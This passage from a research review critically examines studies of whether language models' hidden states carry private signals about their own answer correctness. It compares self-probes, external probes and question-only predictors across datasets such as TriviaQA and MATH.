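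A question-only score can also be high on one dataset and low on another. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, trained ModernBERT, an encoder, to predict from the question whether Qwen 3.5 4B would answer correctly. On BBH, a mixture of reasoning tasks, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for a probe on the hidden state before the answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the encoder scored 0.53 and the probe 0.63. The hidden states came from a version of the model fine-tuned to predict its own correctness, but the fine-tuning raised the probe's score by at most 0.04.

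Alkiek and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that difficulty is visible in BBH's questions, while success on the medical questions depends on whether the model has learned the fact. The explanation for BBH is convincing, because its tasks look different from one another and some are harder than others. The explanation for the medical questions is less certain, because a score of 0.53 shows only that ModernBERT couldn't identify the hard ones, and a doctor might have done much better.

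Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger commercial encoder and found that question-only classifiers beat the hidden-state probe on trivia for all six models. It's therefore risky to draw strong conclusions from a probe's lead over a weak encoder. A lead over several encoders of increasing strength would be better evidence, but Seo and colleagues report results for only one encoder.

### Learning from many models' records

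Question-only predictors can be much stronger than a classifier on top of a small encoder. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a whole language model, Qwen3-8B. In the question-only version, they gave it a question and the name of a target model, and asked it whether that model would respond correctly. The score is the probability it assigns to "yes". Earlier researchers called predictors like this "assessors" and used them to send each question to a suitable model.

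The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with roughly 10,000 for training and 3,500 for testing. A predictor trained only on Llama 3.1 8B's record had an AUROC of 0.735 on that model's new answers. A predictor trained on the records of eight models reached 0.781 on the same task.

The improvement makes sense if models tend to fail on the same questions. Eight models' wrong answers to a question are better evidence that it is hard than one model's, which might be bad luck. Xiao and colleagues found that in ten MMLU subjects, the eight models' success rates had a standard deviation of less than 5 percentage points. The general predictor also had about eight times as many labelled examples, so more training may explain some of its lead. When the predictors also saw the target's full response, the general one scored 0.890 and the single-model one 0.857. Longer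 training narrowed the gap, raising the scores to 0.912 and 0.894.

Xiao and colleagues found that the target model's name made very little difference when predictors were given the question and the letter of the chosen answer. Leaving the name out lowered the general predictor's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of a predictor trained on one model. The name might matter more with the question alone, because a predictor that is given the answer can evaluate it directly. But most of what the predictor learned seems to apply to language models in general.

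This complicates any attempt to measure self-knowledge by subtracting another predictor's score from a probe's. Suppose a hidden-state probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80 on these questions. It would lead the predictor trained on one record by 0.065 and the predictor trained on eight by 0.019, even though Llama and the probe were the same in both comparisons. The smaller lead would better estimate what only Llama's hidden states provide, and a stronger predictor might remove it.

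An 8-billion-parameter predictor can try to answer the question and use its own difficulty as a sign that Llama will have trouble too. Comparing a probe with this predictor no longer tests whether the probe relies on topic or wording, and comes closer to testing whether the information it uses is specific to Llama. In one of the study's larger tests, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two models to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.753, and Llama 3 70B, predicting its own success, had 0.747.

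## Comparing a model's own states with another model's

Llama 3 70B predicted its own success no better than another model did, which was typical. Xiao and colleagues ran similar comparisons in five model families, with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. However, they fine-tuned their predictors, which they acknowledge may obscure information a model had about its own success. Probes avoid this problem because they leave the model's weights unchanged.

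*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach and colleagues, makes this comparison with probes. The probes predicted whether a target model (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B) answered correctly, using hidden states from the target itself, one of the other two models, or an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Three datasets test factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two test maths (MATH and GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 grade-school problems). The researchers left out the supporting documents that normally come with HotpotQA, so the models had to answer from memory.

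### The premium gap

Every source model read the same question. The researchers saved the hidden state at its last token from every fifth layer and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the *target* model answered correctly. They averaged the AUROC over layers and defined

$$\text{premium gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best external}}$$

A positive gap means that the self-probe beat every external probe, including the one on the embedding model.

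The "Random" bar in their charts does stand for guessing, since an appendix gives the random baseline as an AUROC of 0.5.

The table gives the premium gaps, first on all test questions and then only on questions where the target and the external model got different results.

| Target model | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | All | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.021 | -0.006 | -0.025 |
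| Llama | All | 0.002 | 0.000 | -0.012 | -0.005 | -0.014 |
| Qwen | All | -0.005 | -0.010 | -0.007 | 0.000 | -0.011 |
| Gemma | Disagreement | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | -0.010 | -0.035 |
| Llama | Disagreement | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | -0.011 | 0.012 |
| Qwen | Disagreement | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | -0.004 | -0.060 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe had a significant lead, and only on factual questions. Gemma's states were also usually the best external source for predicting whether the other models answered factual questions correctly. The self-probe's lead therefore probably comes from Gemma representing questions better in general, not from information about itself.

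### Where two models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's states hold a private signal about its own correctness, and that agreement between models made it hard to detect. Two models were both right or both wrong on 77% to 83% of factual questions, depending on the dataset, and on 72% of MATH problems and 82% of GSM1K problems. Two models that were each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on only 52%. With so much agreement, any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma will answer correctly also helps predict whether Llama will.

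They therefore scored the probes again, without retraining them, on the disagreement subset, which contains the questions that only one of the two models got right. In that subset, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong, so a retrained external probe could learn to detect Gemma's success and predict the opposite for Llama.

On these questions, the self-probes had higher AUROCs than the external probes in all nine factual settings, by 0.015 to 0.034, and every gap was significant. Probes with a hidden layer gave similar gaps, from 0.015 to 0.037. The paper summarizes the advantage as about 5%, which is a share of the distance between the best external probe's AUROC and a perfect score.

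No maths gap was significantly positive. This is much stronger evidence against a positive gap on MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 problems, than on GSM1K, where they disagreed on 142 to 216. Random guessing on a set that small gives an AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, so a gap of 0.02 wouldn't reliably show up on GSM1K.

The factual gap also depended on the layer. It was near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and then grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects memory retrieval, which builds up as the model processes the question and differs between models. In maths, no layer gave a consistent advantage.

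They then added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as both a target and a source. All eight gaps on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were significant, but only one of the four on Mintaka was, and Qwen3 32B's gap there was zero. Gemma's and Qwen 2.5's gaps on Mintaka stayed at 0.023 and 0.016 but lost significance, probably because the correction for multiple tests became stricter. Mintaka also has the fewest disagreements, 805 to 973 per pair of the original models.

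### The probes barely beat guessing

The paper gives each gap both in AUROC and as a share of the best external probe's distance from 1.0, so readers can calculate both probes' scores. Gemma's gap of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, which makes the distance 0.50. The best external probe therefore scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

By this calculation, the best external probes scored about 0.48 to 0.56 across the nine factual settings, and the self-probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57. On the full test sets, the external probes scored about 0.73 to 0.81. Any private signal the self-probes detect does little to predict which of two models will be right.

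The design partly explains the low scores. On a disagreement subset, one model's right answers are the other's wrong answers, so a score with an AUROC of 0.6 for one model has an AUROC of 0.4 for the other. A measure of general difficulty therefore can't predict both models' success. This is a strength of the design, because difficulty is an alternative explanation for the results of nearly every other correctness probe. But the design can also push a self-probe below chance. On MATH, Llama's self-probe scored only about 0.38 while Gemma's scored about 0.66, as one would expect if both mostly detected difficulty and the problems that only Llama solved looked harder.

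### A signal that points the wrong way

The disagreement method has a flaw of its own, which is that a self-probe can win without detecting anything.

Suppose Llama and Gemma each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40, both are wrong on 40, and each is the only one to be right on 10. Gemma's states perfectly predict whether Gemma will succeed, while Llama's states contain no information about correctness. A probe trained on Gemma's states to predict Llama's results learns to predict success whenever Gemma will succeed. Its AUROC is 0.80 over all 100 questions but 0 on the 20 where the models differ, because there it ranks every question Llama got wrong above every question Llama got right. Llama's self-probe performs at chance, so its AUROC on those 20 questions is 0.50 and its premium gap is 0.50.

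The external probe keeps the weights it learned on the full training set, so it still uses the external model's signal on the disagreement subset, where that signal lowers the probe's score. Ashuach and colleagues instead describe the subset as eliminating the signal.

The real gaps are far smaller than in this example, but two of the nine resemble it. For Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA, the self-probe scored about 0.50, which is chance level, and the best external probe scored slightly less. The self-probe seems to have scored higher only because the external probe did worse than chance. In the other seven settings, the self-probe scored about 0.52 to 0.57, so it had at least a little predictive power.

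In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that questions on which models disagree are harder and happen to favour self-probes. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes "degrade substantially" and self-probes keep an advantage. But both scores fell sharply for Gemma on TriviaQA, from about 0.73 to 0.50 for the external probe and from about 0.75 to 0.53 for the self-probe. A signal that points the wrong way would also make external probes fall slightly further, so the appendix doesn't rule out that explanation.

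The maths results are more useful because they suggest that selecting disagreements doesn't automatically favour self-probes, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations. If models have no private signal about maths, an external probe has nothing misleading to detect, and the gap would be absent under either explanation. The layer pattern is also ambiguous, because another model's memory retrieval would start to mislead the external probe in the middle layers too.

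Even in the flawed version of the test, the external probes could be misled only if some model's states contained a model-specific signal. The gaps on factual questions are therefore decent evidence that *some* of these models carry private information about their own success, and weaker evidence that each of them does.

The embedding model should be less prone to this problem because it doesn't answer questions, so its states can't signal whether its own answer is correct. The self-probes also beat it on the factual disagreements. However, they were slightly ahead of it on the full factual sets too, so the embedding model may just represent some facts about the questions less well. It is also unclear which questions count as disagreements for a model that gives no answers.

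A fairer test would score both probes only on pairs of questions where the target model got one right and one wrong, while the external model got both right or both wrong. The external model's correctness would then be the same for both questions, so it could not raise or lower the external probe's score.

### An earlier version of the test

In a simpler comparison, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*) fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter models to predict whether they could answer a given TriviaQA question. The models had the same architecture but different training data, and each was trained to predict its own success. The researchers then looked at the 650 test questions that only model A got right and the 826 that only model B got right.

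Model A's average prediction was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone got right. General difficulty can't explain this, because it would shift both models' predictions in the same direction. There is also no external probe whose results could be misleading. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned which topics it was good at, and anyone with the same record could learn that too.

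A second experiment addressed this by training both models on both records. For predicting B's success, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For predicting A's success, both starting points gave 0.863. Kadavath and colleagues call the results mixed but encouraging. Model B may simply have been better at this kind of prediction, as Gemma was in the later study.

Recent work on predicting other kinds of behaviour has mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting their own. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on claims about their own behaviour and about the other's, and the model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well as the one trained on its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports an advantage for self-prediction in one pair of models on one task, but not consistently,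 and a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama itself could.

### Recall or truth

Even if the factual gap is real, the signal behind it may reflect recall rather than whether the answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of the question.

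A model can make two kinds of error. A model that has seen almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is little more than a guess. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with Chicago. That association gives the right answer when the prompt is about where he studied.

To separate the two kinds, Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked attention from the words naming the subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. They then tested how well several predictors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

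| Predictor | Associated errors, LLaMA | Unassociated errors, LLaMA | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probe is very good at detecting when the model has nothing to recall (unassociated errors) but much worse at detecting when it has recalled the wrong thing (associated errors). It would still appear to predict correctness well on an ordinary dataset, because LLaMA made about five times as many unassociated errors as associated ones.

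Training a model to decline questions gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused to answer 82% of new prompts of the same kind, but after fine-tuning on associated errors, it refused only 33%.

Cheang and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that hidden states don't encode truthfulness, since 0.69 and 0.63 are both above chance. However, some of the above-chance performance could come from the question. If associated errors are more common for birthplaces than for universities, a probe could do better than chance by recognizing which relation the question asks about.

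A self-probe could therefore beat every external probe by detecting that its own model has found a strong association, whether or not the association is right. This would explain why the premium gap appears on factual questions but not on MATH, since recall differs between models and matters much less in maths. The self-probe would be using private information, but that information wouldn't show that the model knows its answer is correct. Researchers could test for more than recall by measuring the gap using only correct answers and associated errors, which are wrong answers that also come from a strong association.

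Recall is also largely predictable from outside the model, which may be why the gap is so small. Page views alone separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.93 for the probe. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to "This text discusses" followed by a list of its names and nouns. Probes on the target's states for this text kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' improvement over guessing on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, the new probes fell to chance, presumably because words like "savings account" don't reveal how hard the arithmetic is.

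### Whether the model uses the signal

A positive gap shows that a classifier can extract information from Llama's states that it can't extract from Gemma's, but Llama might give the same answers if that information were erased. Ashuach and colleagues call their analysis correlational and suggest steering along the probe's direction as the next step.

Similar attempts at steering have failed. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights, the difference between average states and three trained adapters. The outputs changed, but not as intended. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe predicted the correctness of medical answers with an AUROC of 0.716 on held-out responses, but steering with fixed directions didn't correct the errors and sometimes lowered accuracy. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*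 (2026) cautions that even if a probe finds a direction involved in the model's later reasoning, a different direction may work better for steering.

The model may use the signal despite these failures. If a model detects that it lacks a fact, raising its confidence can't supply that fact, so steering might change whether it answers without making the answer more accurate.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model uses its own confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They built a steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's hidden states on 500 other questions. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they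 lowered it.

This is much better evidence that a model uses a signal than any comparison between probes, but it concerns a different signal. The model had answered correctly in all 50 trials, so the direction can't have come from contrasting right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues also defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the decision to abstain. To connect the two lines of work, researchers would have to steer along the direction found by a self-probe with a premium gap and check whether the model abstains more often on the questions it would get wrong.
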